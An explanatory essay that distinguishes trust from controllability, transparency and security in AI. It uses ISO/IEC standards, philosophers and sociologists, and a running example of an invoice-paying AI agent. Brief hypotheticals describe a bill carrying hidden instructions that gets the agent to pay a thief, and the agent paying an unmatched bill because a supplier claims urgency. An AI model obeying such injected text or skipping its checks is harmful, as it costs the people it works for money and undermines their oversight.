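# Trust, controllability, transparency and security in AI systems: how the concepts differ

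## What do trust, control, transparency and security mean for an AI system?

Companies, regulators and researchers use the terms trust, controllability, transparency and security when they discuss whether to hand a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Control and security are engineering terms, while trust was a subject for philosophers, economists and psychologists long before anyone applied it to software. People often list the four together when they talk about AI, and sometimes substitute one for another. They argue that if an AI system's owners can stop, inspect or protect it, the system deserves trust or no longer needs any. Deserving trust and not needing it are different claims, and seeing how they differ requires using the terms carefully.

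Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an AI agent as something automated that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This agent reads suppliers' bills, compares each with the company's purchase orders and instructs the bank to pay. The finance director, who is responsible for the money, wants to know whether the company can stop the agent, whether it can see what the agent does, whether outsiders can tamper with the agent, and whether the company trusts it. The IT department can answer the first three questions by examining the agent and the software around it, but somebody has to ask the director to find out whether she trusts it.

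### Trust

Trust involves a trustor, a trustee (a person, an organisation or a system) and something the trustor counts on the trustee to do. The director may trust the agent to pay a bill that matches a purchase order but not to spot a forged one, so the question "do you trust the agent?" is incomplete unless it names a task. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, suggest asking "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. The trustor matters too. In another review that they cite, average trust in AI systems ranged from about 47 on a 100-point scale in Spain to about 80 in Malaysia, though people in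 different countries may simply use such scales differently.

Most psychologists who study trust in AI start from a 1995 definition by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. As Everett and colleagues quote it, trust is "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will perform a particular action. In the original definition, the action also matters to the trusting party, and the willingness does not depend on being able to monitor or control the other party. In this sense, the director trusts the agent if she is willing to let the company's money depend on what it does because she expects it to pay the right bills.

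The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* also centres on vulnerability, but of a more personal kind. On her first approximation, to trust someone is to accept that they could show you ill will, or a lack of good will, without expecting them to. Baier also used a three-place form, though a slightly different one, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Her account explains why being let down by a trusted person feels like betrayal, while being let down by a shelf is only a nuisance. It fits very well with the clerk who used to pay the invoices, but it fits the agent badly unless the agent has a will that could be good or ill. Some philosophers conclude that, strictly speaking, nobody can trust a machine.

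Engineering definitions of trust require much less. *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence that a product or system will behave as intended. This definition requires neither vulnerability nor good will. If the director has watched the agent handle play money for a month and feels confident about it, she trusts it by the ISO/IEC definition. By Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, she has not yet had to trust it, because a mistake would have cost her nothing. Whether trust requires something to be at risk is itself disputed. As a working definition, trust is an attitude of counting on a trustee for something that matters while remaining open to being let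 down, though accounts differ on what else it requires.

### The attitude, the act and the trustee

People also use "trust" for two things other than this attitude. One is the act of relying. When the director switches the agent on and sends the clerk to other work, she delegates, which means she hands over a task and plans on its being done. She might delegate without any trust because head office told her to, or she might trust the agent entirely and still pay every bill by hand because the auditors insist.

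Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, distinguish trust from reliance by how each is measured. Trust is an attitude that researchers mostly measure with questionnaires, whereas reliance is behaviour they can observe, for instance by counting how often people change their answer after seeing an AI recommendation. A study that records only these changes has therefore not measured trust. Trust and reliance do not always match in practice. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

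Trustworthiness means the qualities that make trust in a trustee well placed, whether or not anyone trusts it. The agent may be excellent, yet the director may distrust it because she has read about another company's disaster. A poor agent may also be presented well enough to win her trust. Scharowski and colleagues separate the trustee's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness that a trustor perceives, and only the perceived kind can affect the director's trust. Ideally, her trust matches the agent's actual trustworthiness, which researchers call calibration. If she trusts the agent too much, she will misuse it, and if she trusts it too little, she will leave a good tool unused.

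Trusting too little is also not quite the same as distrusting. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 participants interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and had them rate what they saw on the field's most common trust questionnaire, which has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Its designers had treated all the items as one scale running from distrust to trust. That model fitted the data badly, and the fit was acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as two separate factors. Some of the split could come from the wording, since all the distrust items are negative and people tend to answer negative items differently. The distinction is still plausible, because the director may neither trust nor distrust the agent on the day it arrives.

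Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named ability, benevolence and integrity as the qualities that make a trustee worthy of trust. ISO/IEC use the same three headings in their overview and adapt them to machines. Ability becomes robustness, safety and reliability, and benevolence becomes the extent to which people believe that the system does good or at least no harm. ISO/IEC formally define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", which is stricter than ordinary usage because it requires verification to be possible. If the agent always paid the right bills but nobody could check, it would be trustworthy in the everyday sense but not by the ISO/IEC definition.

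### Control, transparency and security

The ISO/IEC overview defines control as "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives". By this broad definition, the agent itself controls the payments. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses a narrower sense from engineering, in which control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ. Control in this sense is something somebody does, and it consists of checking and intervening.

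Controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in its functioning. A company has controllability but no control if its stop button works but nobody is watching the payments. ISO/IEC give two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to present its states to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. For the invoice agent, this means showing which payments are pending and cancelling one on request. To control a payment, the cancellation must arrive before the bank sends the money. The specification calls a system out of control when it is in an unsafe state and can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions. The causes it mentions include a broken connection, exhausted resources and security.

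The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines transparency separately for organisations and for systems. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to the relevant stakeholders in a form they can understand. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders, as ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) restates the definition. So the firm that sold the agent could be open about its testing while the agent keeps no record of its payments, or the reverse.

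The definition of transparency changed from information being "made available" in the 2022 vocabulary to its being "communicated" in ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). If the agent writes every payment to a log file on a server that the director has never heard of, it arguably meets the older definition but not the newer one. Neither definition requires total openness, and both come with a warning that disclosing the wrong things can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. A company would understandably not publish the exact rule by which its agent accepts a bill, for example.

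Seeing what the agent did is also different from understanding why it did it, which is the concern of explainability. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working list of definitions for the joint committee on AI, gives the 2022 definition as a system's property of expressing the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. The 2025 definition shifts the emphasis from the system to its audience, with explainability now enabling "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". An explanation that satisfies a programmer may not help the director understand why the agent acted as it did.

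The ISO/IEC document on explainability also distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system based a decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient reason for the decision, whether or not the system relied on it. Suppose the agent reports that it paid a bill because the bill matched a purchase order. If the match would have been sufficient reason to pay, the report is a justification. But the agent may actually have paid because the sender's name looked familiar, and it may later pay a forger who uses a familiar name.

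The 2020 overview defines security as the degree to which a system protects information and data so that people and other systems have only the access that fits their authorisation. This wording, like the overview's definition of trust, comes from a 2011 standard on software quality, the relevant part of which has since been replaced by ISO/IEC's *Product quality model* (2023). The newer definition of security adds defence against attacks by malicious actors. This addition is useful for the invoice agent. The old wording covers a thief who steals the company's bank details, but a thief who sends a bill with hidden instructions for the agent may get paid without unauthorised access to anything.

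### Three properties and an attitude

Controllability, transparency and security are properties of a system and its setting, whereas trust is a person's attitude, so trust can change independently of the other three. Suppose an engineer removes an AI agent's stop function. The agent is immediately no longer controllable, but a director who trusts the agent and doesn't know about the change will trust it as much as before. She may also lose that trust after reading a worrying news story, even if the agent's code hasn't changed.

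The setting matters because a system is controllable by someone, transparent to someone and secure against someone. If only one employee has the password for cancelling payments and she can't be reached, the company temporarily can't control the agent, even though the software hasn't changed. Like trust, these properties depend on who the person is, but they depend on the person's position, such as having a password, access or the knowledge needed to read a log, rather than on their opinion of the agent. The employee can cancel a payment whether she trusts the agent, distrusts it or has never thought about it.

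Trustworthiness is a property of the system, though the ISO/IEC definition doesn't quite fit this description. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations, so the agent can become less trustworthy just because its owners start to expect more.

### What "substitute" could mean

Somebody who offers control as a substitute for trust could mean any of three things. People may also have two other relations in mind that they don't call substitution. The table illustrates all five using a stop button on the invoice agent, though the example could use transparency or security instead of control.

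| Relation | The claim about the stop button | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | To be able to stop the agent is to trust it | A case of one without the other |
| Same job | The button makes it acceptable to hand over the invoices, as trust would have done | A handover that remains unacceptable until somebody trusts the agent |
| No trust needed | With the button in place, nobody has to trust anyone or anything | Something the company must still count on, such as the person watching the button |
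| Evidence | Using the button gives the company reasons to trust the agent, or not to | The company knows no more about the agent than it did before |
| Component | The button is part of what makes the agent worthy of trust | The agent would deserve just as much trust without it |

Trust and security do not mean the same thing. The Friday-night engineer is a counterexample, and a person's attitude, such as a finance director's trust, cannot be identical to a property of software. Few people would defend the claim that the two are the same if they saw it written out. People mostly imply it by accident, as when a company announces that customers can trust its product and then lists the product's security features.

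The claim that control does the same job as trust is easily confused with the claim that control makes trust unnecessary, but the two need different evidence. Suppose the bank refuses any payment by the agent above 500 euros. The director may now be content to hand over the small bills without forming any view of the agent, because she can afford the most she could lose on a single bill. The cap has done a job that trust might have done. But some trust may remain, because she is still counting on the bank to enforce the cap and on the agent not to pay the wrong supplier 499 euros many times over. Someone can accept this and still hold that the cap does the same job as trust, but anyone who holds that it makes trust unnecessary has to explain this reliance away.

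The milder kind of substitution does occur among safeguards. ISO/IEC note that controllability can be important for AI systems whose underlying techniques cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour. If you cannot find out why the agent pays what it pays, it matters more that you can stop it. Whether a safeguard can substitute for trust in the same way remains an open question.

The standards mostly relate trust to the other concepts in one of two competing ways, treating them either as evidence for trust or as components of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC treat explainability as evidence when they write that it can help users decide how much to rely on an AI system, because it may uncover unwanted bias. The 2020 overview treats security and transparency as components, listing them among the characteristics of trustworthiness in a note to the definition. Controllability is missing from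 that list, which is explicitly a list of examples. The 2022 vocabulary does cover controllability under the heading of trustworthiness, next to explainability and transparency, while the 2024 specification says that it "can enhance" a system's trustworthiness. In these documents, the case for treating control as a component is therefore slightly weaker than the case for security or transparency.

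Something that makes an agent more trustworthy is also different from evidence that the agent is trustworthy. If the agent encrypts its messages to the bank and nobody has told the director, the encryption makes the agent more trustworthy without giving her a reason to trust it. A payment log can give her evidence about the agent without making it any better at paying bills. She may learn from the log that the agent is worse than she thought, in which case she should trust it less.

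A single safeguard can stand in more than one of these relations, sometimes with opposite effects. The log lets the director manage with less trust in the agent if she reads it every evening and corrects the mistakes. But after a year of reading it and finding no mistakes, she has grounds to trust the agent more, and perhaps to stop reading the log.

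## Does trust require accepting uncertainty?

The finance director who has read the payment log for a year without finding a mistake may decide to stop reading it. Many theorists would say that she only starts to trust the agent at that point, because until then she was checking it. They have in mind an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust someone is to depend on them for something when they could let you down.
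2. If you had full knowledge of what they would do, or full control over it, they could not let you down.
3. So you can trust someone only where some uncertainty remains.

This is the argument from residual uncertainty, the chance of being let down that remains after all checks and safeguards. If the argument is right, a perfect safeguard would not make the director trust the agent more, because it would leave her nothing to trust the agent with. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has used the argument against the idea that better security creates trust.

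Few theorists dispute that trust involves dependence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the person who trusts as open to betrayal, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman include vulnerability in their definition. The claim about knowledge and control is less simple, because the two work differently. If the director dictated every payment, the agent could not pay the wrong bill. Full knowledge would only keep her from being surprised. If she knew for certain that the agent would pay a forged bill on Tuesday, she would cancel the payment. With either full control or full knowledge, she would no longer be relying on the agent in a way that left her open to being let down.

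### Where the uncertainty comes from

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave an early version of the argument in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906). He described trust (his translator mostly wrote "confidence") as a hypothesis about someone's future conduct that is sure enough to act on, and placed it between knowing a person and not knowing them. He wrote that "the possession of full knowledge does away with the need of trusting," but someone who knows nothing about another person cannot trust them either.

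How much the trustor has to know about the other party depends on the dealings between them. In Simmel's example, a merchant who sells grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay, because custom, institutions and public opinion make the rest of the buyer's behaviour predictable. A merchant who takes on a business partner has to know the partner's morals and temperament as well.

Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, focused more on the trustor's choice than on her knowledge. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), he distinguished trust from confidence. People out for a Sunday walk are confident that no car will leave the road and hit them. They ignore the possibility because it is rare and because they wouldn't know what else to do. Parents who leave a babysitter alone in their flat are trusting, because they could have stayed at home. If things go wrong, the walkers will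 blame something outside themselves, while the parents may also regret their own decision.

Luhmann had earlier called trust a risky investment. In this essay he adds that a situation calls for trust only if the possible damage could exceed the advantage the trustor hopes for. Otherwise, he thinks, she can simply calculate that the risk is acceptable. By this test, the director would not need to trust the agent if she could lose at most 500 euros and stood to save a clerk's salary.

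The sociologist Diego Gambetta, who edited the volume in which Luhmann's essay appeared, defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another agent will perform a particular action, as quoted in the online literature review *Theoretical Foundations of Trust*. The trustor makes this estimate before she can monitor the action, or regardless of whether she ever can. On this definition, the uncertainty comes partly from timing. The director has to judge today whether the agent will pay tomorrow's bills correctly, before she can check tomorrow's log.

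The political scientist Russell Hardin attributed the uncertainty to the discretion of the person being trusted. When we act on trust, we let other people affect our interests, and they may abuse that power. Hardin thought we trust people when we believe they have their own reasons to take our interests seriously, such as wanting the relationship to continue. An incentive like this makes betrayal less likely, but people sometimes act against their incentives.

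The organisation theorist Guido Möllering objects that reasons of this kind are never quite enough for trust. In *The Nature of Trust* (2001), he took from Simmel the idea of a "further element", a kind of faith, that takes people from having grounds for trust to trusting. In a later book chapter, *The Leap of Faith* (2006), he calls this step suspension. He illustrates it with a study by Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer of temporary teams such as film crews, whose members behave as if they trusted one another despite having little shared history.

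Möllering finds three bases for the crew's trust. The members have reasons to trust one another, because everyone's reputation depends on the film. They have routines, because everyone roughly knows what each role involves. They also commit cautiously at first, then commit more as the work goes well. Even with all three, a camera operator may still turn out to be incompetent or leave for a better job. The others go ahead as if the doubt had gone away, which Möllering calls "suspension". He is probably right that the three bases leave a gap, but the term names the step across it better than it explains it. He suggests several ways to understand that step, including as a useful fiction and as an act of will.

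### Possible failure, perceived failure and choice

These theorists are not all discussing the same thing. The argument conflates three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that failure is possible, that the trustor thinks it is possible, and that she chooses to act without removing the possibility.

Suppose every bill the agent receives this month will be genuine and match a purchase order, and the agent never makes mistakes with such bills. It cannot fail this month, but the director doesn't know this. When she hands over the bills, she trusts the agent as much as she would trust one that could fail. So trust does not require failure to be actually possible. If it did, she would have to check next week's bills to find out whether she trusts the agent today.

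Trust may not even require the trustor to think that failure is possible. A man might give his spare keys to his oldest friend without it ever occurring to him that the friend could rob the house. He seems to trust this friend more than a neighbour whose honesty he has wondered about.

Simmel noticed cases like this in a footnote, where he sets aside a faith in other people that does not rest on proof and may even survive proof that they are unworthy of it. He says this faith falls outside both knowing and not knowing, though he suspects that even the most carefully reasoned trust contains some of it. Luhmann could answer that the man has confidence in his friend rather than trust. But then the man's wary dealings with the neighbour would count as trust and his friendship would not, which seems backwards.

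I think a better answer is available if we distinguish feeling certain from having evidence that settles the matter.

The man feels certain, but nothing he knows about his friend rules out betrayal. Similarly, the director's evidence doesn't rule out the agent failing this month, even though it in fact cannot fail. The most defensible version of the argument therefore requires only that the trustor's evidence not rule out being let down, whether or not she is thinking about that possibility.

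Accepting uncertainty is not enough for trust. A gambler who bets 100 euros on a single number at roulette accepts that she could lose, but she doesn't trust the wheel. Pettit (2004) explains part of the difference. To rely on other people is to act on the premise that they are likely to behave in a certain way. On a wheel with 37 pockets, the gambler's number comes up once in 37 spins on average, so she hopes for it but doesn't rely on it.

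Even with better odds, the gambler's bet would not be trust. If she covered 36 of the 37 numbers, she would be relying on the ball to miss the last one, but it would still be strange to say she trusted it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that a bare probability leaves out the trustor's beliefs about the trustee's mind. A roulette ball has no mind to have beliefs about. It is harder to say whether an AI agent has enough of one, but the gambler example at least shows that accepting a risk is different from trusting.

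Choosing to take the risk doesn't seem necessary for trust either, and is more a part of delegation than of trust. A patient who can reach only one surgeon has to depend on him, but she may trust or distrust him. Luhmann admits that people can see the same visit to a doctor either as unavoidable or as a risky choice. Hardin treated trust as a kind of belief, and people do not normally choose their beliefs, only whether to act on them. If head office imposes the invoice agent on the director, she has not chosen the risk, but she still has some attitude towards the agent.

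### Trust as not asking

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust that seems to involve no uncertainty, at least from the trustor's point of view. Nguyen says that to trust X to do P is to have "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". The trustor is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P, and to turn aside questions about whether she should accept it. Strong enough evidence can still make her reconsider, but minor doubts don't.

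Nguyen's main example is rock climbing. A novice halfway up a wall depends on the rope for her life. She may have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, but she still worries about it, so in Nguyen's terms she relies on the rope without yet trusting it. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off repeatedly from a little above their last anchor point until they are bored. After enough falls, the climber stops thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb.

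Nguyen also describes losing his trust in other drivers after one hit his car head-on. He relied on them as much as before, and his opinion of the average driver's goodwill had not changed, but he could no longer drive without constantly suspecting them. The example suggests that trust can disappear while the reliance and the judgement behind it stay the same.

Unlike Baier's account, Nguyen's does not require the trustee to have a will. He thinks people can trust the ground, a calendar app or a search engine in this way, and even feel betrayed by them, because they have made these things part of how they think and act. He presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the forms of trust people have in each other. On his account, the director could trust her invoice agent without deciding whether it has intentions.

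Nguyen's view conflicts with the argument from residual uncertainty if the argument requires the trustor to keep the risk in mind. Nguyen says that an experienced climber trusts her rope precisely because she gives it no thought. His view is compatible with the argument if it requires only that her evidence not rule out failure, because the rope could still be damaged even though she has stopped asking whether it is. Möllering's suspension similarly lets people act without first resolving their doubts.

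Someone who thinks trust fills a gap in the evidence would still expect each successful fall to reduce the need for trust, whereas Nguyen thinks successful falls make trust possible. Both can be right, because the falls shrink the gap and also make it easier to ignore. But Nguyen's definition alone does not require a gap. Most people also have an unquestioning attitude towards the fact that two and two make four, and it would be odd to say that they trust it. To exclude such cases, his account needs something like the possibility of being let down, which all his examples contain.

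Frederiksen, who interviewed people about trust for *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, concludes that trusting and thinking in terms of risk are two different ways to handle uncertainty. A person who thinks in terms of risk weighs the possible outcomes, whereas a person who trusts forms a positive expectation despite not knowing enough to be sure. This conclusion fits the man with the spare keys better than it fits Luhmann's view that trusting requires seeing a risk and taking it.

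### Would anyone miss trust?

A critic could accept the whole argument and conclude that trust is not worth much. In the 1970s, the legal scholar Richard Posner responded to the claim that people need privacy because trust depends on it. He argued that trust is merely an imperfect substitute for information, and he saw no reason to miss it if full information made it unnecessary. In the invoice agent example, his point would be that the director wants correct payments and should happily give up trust for a reliable way of knowing that she will get them.

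One answer is that people have limited attention as well as limited information. Simmel observed that modern life rests on countless assumptions that no individual could verify. Nguyen adds that people have finite minds, so they have to stop reconsidering some things to think about others. If the director received a complete record of the agent's actions, she would still have to read it, and she could not do the rest of her job while reading. Trust would then substitute for attention, and more information would not give her more attention and might use up what she has.

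Nguyen reports a deeper reply from the philosopher Karen Jones. She imagines a world in which everyone is fully rational, follows the other moral norms and is perfectly transparent to everyone else, but nobody trusts anybody. Nobody is trustworthy in her sense either, because nobody treats being counted on as a reason to act. People there would be safe and could predict one another. But they could not directly enlist one another's help, so they could not make new plans that depended on other people's active cooperation. If Jones is right, information would not replace everything that trust provides.

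Her reply creates a problem for the argument from residual uncertainty. Her world lacks people who respond to being counted on. Suppose we add such people and keep the perfect transparency, so that everyone can see that the others will respond. They could then ask for one another's help knowing they would get it. If this counts as trust, then trust does not require uncertainty. Otherwise, Jones has shown the value of responsiveness rather than trust, and Posner can say that full information about responsive people would be better still. A defender of trust could save the argument, but only by claiming that full knowledge of other people is impossible because free people can always change their minds.

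Posner's position is stronger for machines than for people. A friend may be hurt if you check up on her, and she may try harder because you are counting on her. An ordinary invoice agent does neither, so the director loses nothing of that kind by replacing trust with information, though she still has limited attention for checking.

### A formal definition for AI

Computer scientists have built accepted risk into a definition of trust in AI. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines Human-AI trust using a human H, an AI model M and a contract C. The contract is whatever behaviour H expects, such as accuracy, fairness or privacy. M is trustworthy to C if it can maintain C. H trusts M to maintain C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and H accepts vulnerability to M's actions.

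They treat perceived risk as a precondition for trust. H must see some outcome as undesirable, and as possible but not certain. In their example, a loan officer uses an AI credit score. By their definition, she can trust the score only if she would mind a wrong one, because the applicant might default, and only if she understands that the score could be wrong.

Asking participants whether they trust an AI therefore does not measure trust if they already know the answer or lose nothing when the AI gets it wrong. To illustrate the problem, Jacovi and colleagues examined the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explaining the outputs of language-processing systems. They asked whether each task would take a person real effort, using the length of the text as a rough measure, and whether a mistake would have undesirable consequences. By these rough thresholds, only two or three of the seven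 tasks met both conditions, including working out from a scientific article whether a medical treatment had an effect. The same criticism would apply to the director's month with play money.

The contract matters because the same model can deserve trust for one purpose and not for another. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time but whose mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose it scores loan applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed, and is right about 80% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed. An explanation that reveals this pattern gives the loan officer grounds to trust the model about salaried applicants, although its overall accuracy has not changed. As Simmel's remark about complete ignorance suggests, information here makes trust possible instead of displacing it.

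Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust by what causes it. Trust is warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change the trust. If a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface, making the model worse at its task would not change the interface or the trust. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails the user.

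They propose a test based on this definition. A researcher measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. If the company secretly replaced the invoice agent with a worse one for a month and the director's trust didn't change, her trust was probably based on something other than the agent's performance. But she might also have been unable to notice the difference. The test's result therefore depends on how much information she gets as well as on why she trusts the agent.

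Requiring the trustor to perceive a risk creates the same difficulty as the case of the man with the spare keys. Nguyen's experienced climber does not think about the risk, so if perceiving a risk means having it in mind, she does not trust the rope. The definition works better if H only has to be able to recognise the risk when asked.

The definition of warranted trust also relies on a contrast between people and machines that now looks too sharp. Jacovi and colleagues note that a capable and well-meaning person may fail through bad luck, such as catching a cold, which makes it hard to say whether that person was trustworthy. They think AI avoids this problem because its capabilities are well defined. That may be true of a model that sorts images into categories, but an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays through a bank can also fail through bad luck, for example if the bank's server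 is down.

### Certainty as a limit

The argument from residual uncertainty implies that trust would end if uncertainty disappeared altogether, but not that trust shrinks whenever uncertainty does. On Gambetta's definition, trust grows as uncertainty shrinks. If the director raises her estimate of the chance that the agent will pay a bill correctly from 95% to 99%, she trusts it more. Yet according to the argument, she would stop trusting it if her estimate reached 100%.

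This looks less strange once we separate how much trust the director has from how much she needs. As her estimate rises, she trusts the agent more, while the chance of failure she has to accept gets smaller. People who say that a safeguard replaces trust usually mean that it reduces the need for trust, while those who say that a good record builds trust mean that it increases the trust people have.

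Whether complete certainty is ever reached is a factual question that the argument cannot settle. In *The Leap of Faith*, Möllering writes that certainty about the members of a film crew would make trust obsolete, but that such certainty cannot exist. Möllering (2005) argues that the same is true of relationships that involve control, using the diary of a publisher who negotiated a book deal with a prominent politician. Positive expectations in these relationships also require suspension of doubt, he argues, because certainty is unattainable.

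The safeguards around the invoice agent also leave some uncertainty. A stop button helps only if somebody presses it in time, and a log shows a wrong payment only after the agent has made it. Suppose these safeguards cut the agent's error rate from 5% to 1%. If the company receives 2,000 bills a month, the director can expect about 20 wrong payments instead of 100, but she doesn't know which payments will be wrong.

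## How do Castelfranchi and Falcone relate trust to control?

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council, think two observers can disagree about whether someone trusts an agent and both be right, because they use "trust" for different things. For example, a director may hand over her invoices to an agent, read its log and keep a stop button, but still expect 20 wrong payments a month. One observer will say that she trusts the agent, because she has accepted the remaining risk. The other will say that she trusts her safeguards, and that she installed them because she did not trust the agent.

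In *Trust and control* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that control and trust exclude each other if trust means trust in the trustee. But they argue that trust in the trustee is only one component of the trust a person needs before she relies on someone else's action. Control works against that component but helps to complete the overall trust. They made the same argument in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* (2002), and in their book *Trust Theory* (2010) they call the component "strict trust" and the overall trust "broad trust".

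### The beliefs that make up trust

In this theory, only someone with goals can trust, because trust always concerns something the trustor wants. The director wants each supplier to receive the right sum on time. Castelfranchi and Falcone break trust like hers down into a set of beliefs, which are easiest to see with the clerk who used to pay the invoices.

She believes in the clerk's competence (he can do the job) and his disposition (he will actually do it). Since the clerk has a mind, his disposition depends on his willingness (he intends to pay the bills) and his persistence (he won't drop the task when something more interesting turns up). He should also believe in his own ability, since it is difficult to trust someone who doesn't trust himself.

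The other beliefs concern the director's own situation. Dependence is her belief that she needs the clerk, or is at least better off relying on him. Fulfilment is her belief that the suppliers will be paid. People express this belief when they say they trust *that* something will happen, and they can hold it without trusting anyone in particular. A new director might not know who pays the bills and still expect the payments to go out, because they always have.

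The theory requires willingness only of trustees that have minds, and the invoice agent, which may have no intentions, may not be one of them. If a trustee has no mind, the trustor just has to believe that it will do what she needs. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) later say explicitly in *Trust* that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people.

The difference between being able to do something and doing it matters for machines too. The agent may be able to notice that a bill has no purchase order, yet pay it because the supplier wrote that the matter is urgent. More training in reading bills would not help. So below, the agent's "willingness" means only that it does what the director asked when it is able to.

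### Why one probability is not enough

Castelfranchi and Falcone deny that trust is merely a subjective probability, as it is on Gambetta's definition. If it were, they concede, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of business dealings. Williamson argued that people in business estimate risks and decide whether to take them, and that calling this trust only makes it sound friendlier.

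Their example is an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose daughter is going to walk home with a boy from her brother's school. Mr Brown asks his son what the boy is like, how his parents brought him up and whether he is decent, not whether he can paint or what colour his car is. Nor does he ask how probable it is that the boy will assault her. A theory about the boy's mind can explain why some facts about him matter and others don't, but a bare probability cannot.

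The same probability of success can also have different causes, and the theory separates internal causes from external ones. Suppose two companies each expect 94% of their payments to go through correctly. At one, the agent gets 6% of the bills wrong and the bank never fails. At the other, the agent makes no mistakes but the bank's system loses 6% of the payments. Only a better agent would help the first company, and only a better bank would help the second.

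The two directors might also decide differently about delegating, even though they face the same overall risk. Some people will give a difficult task to someone they trust completely but won't give an easy one to someone they doubt. Others do the reverse.

A defender of Williamson could reply that all this calls only for more probabilities. The two companies differ in how likely the agent is to fail and how likely the bank is to fail, and any competent risk analyst would estimate these separately. This reply has some force, since Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves calculate a degree of trust by multiplying numbers. They show that the final number is not enough by itself, but not that someone with all the component numbers would lack anything more than an account of where those numbers came from.

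Castelfranchi later worked with Hübner, Ben-Naim and others on a logical version of the theory that does without the numbers. They built it from concepts such as the trustor's goals because they thought that reducing trust to a number loses important properties.

### What counts as control

In an early paper on software agents, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi used "control" just for checking whether another action had succeeded. In their theory of trust, it covers both checking, which they call feedback, and intervention. They list five kinds of intervention, which for the invoice agent might look like this:

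| Intervention | What the director does |
|---|---|
| Stopping the task | She switches the agent off, and the bills wait |
| Substitution | She pays some of the bills herself |
| Correcting the delegation | She changes the task, so that the agent prepares payments but no longer sends them |
| Making the delegation more or less specific | She dictates the order in which to pay suppliers, or leaves the order to the agent |
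| Repairing the delegation | She leaves the agent's task as it is and adds a step, such as asking a supplier to return a double payment |

The director also has to decide who, if anyone, will check the payments. Falcone and Castelfranchi give four options. She can check them herself, give the checking to a third party, leave it to the agent, or do without it. She can also count on hearing about missed payments without arranging anything, because suppliers complain when nobody pays them. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation, in which a person builds someone else's independent action into her own plan without any request or agreement. Suppliers are less likely to complain about being paid twice, however, so relying on them could miss double payments.

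How much there is to check depends on how openly she delegates. In closed delegation, she specifies the task completely, such as paying a set sum to a particular supplier on Friday. In open delegation, she gives the agent a result to bring about, such as keeping the suppliers paid, and the agent works out how. Open delegation lets the agent use information she doesn't have, but it also makes the agent more likely to do something she didn't expect.

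*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, notes that most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent acts, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it acted correctly. The director constantly has to judge whether the agent should have acted if she has told it to keep the suppliers happy, but hardly at all if she has dictated the payment.

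### How control opposes one kind of trust and completes another

Strict trust is the director's belief that the agent itself is competent and willing. Broad trust is her overall expectation that the suppliers will get the right money. It includes strict trust, her beliefs about outside conditions, such as the bank's connection, and her beliefs about any control she has put in place. Broad trust, rather than strict trust, has to be high enough for her to delegate.

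Strict trust and control can therefore substitute for each other up to a point. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that someone needs less trust in a contractor when the surroundings are safe and reliable, and can accept less monitoring when she trusts the contractor strongly. But they object to describing this as replacing trust with surveillance or a contract. In their view, the director who adds a payment log still has to trust, although the log changes what her trust consists of.

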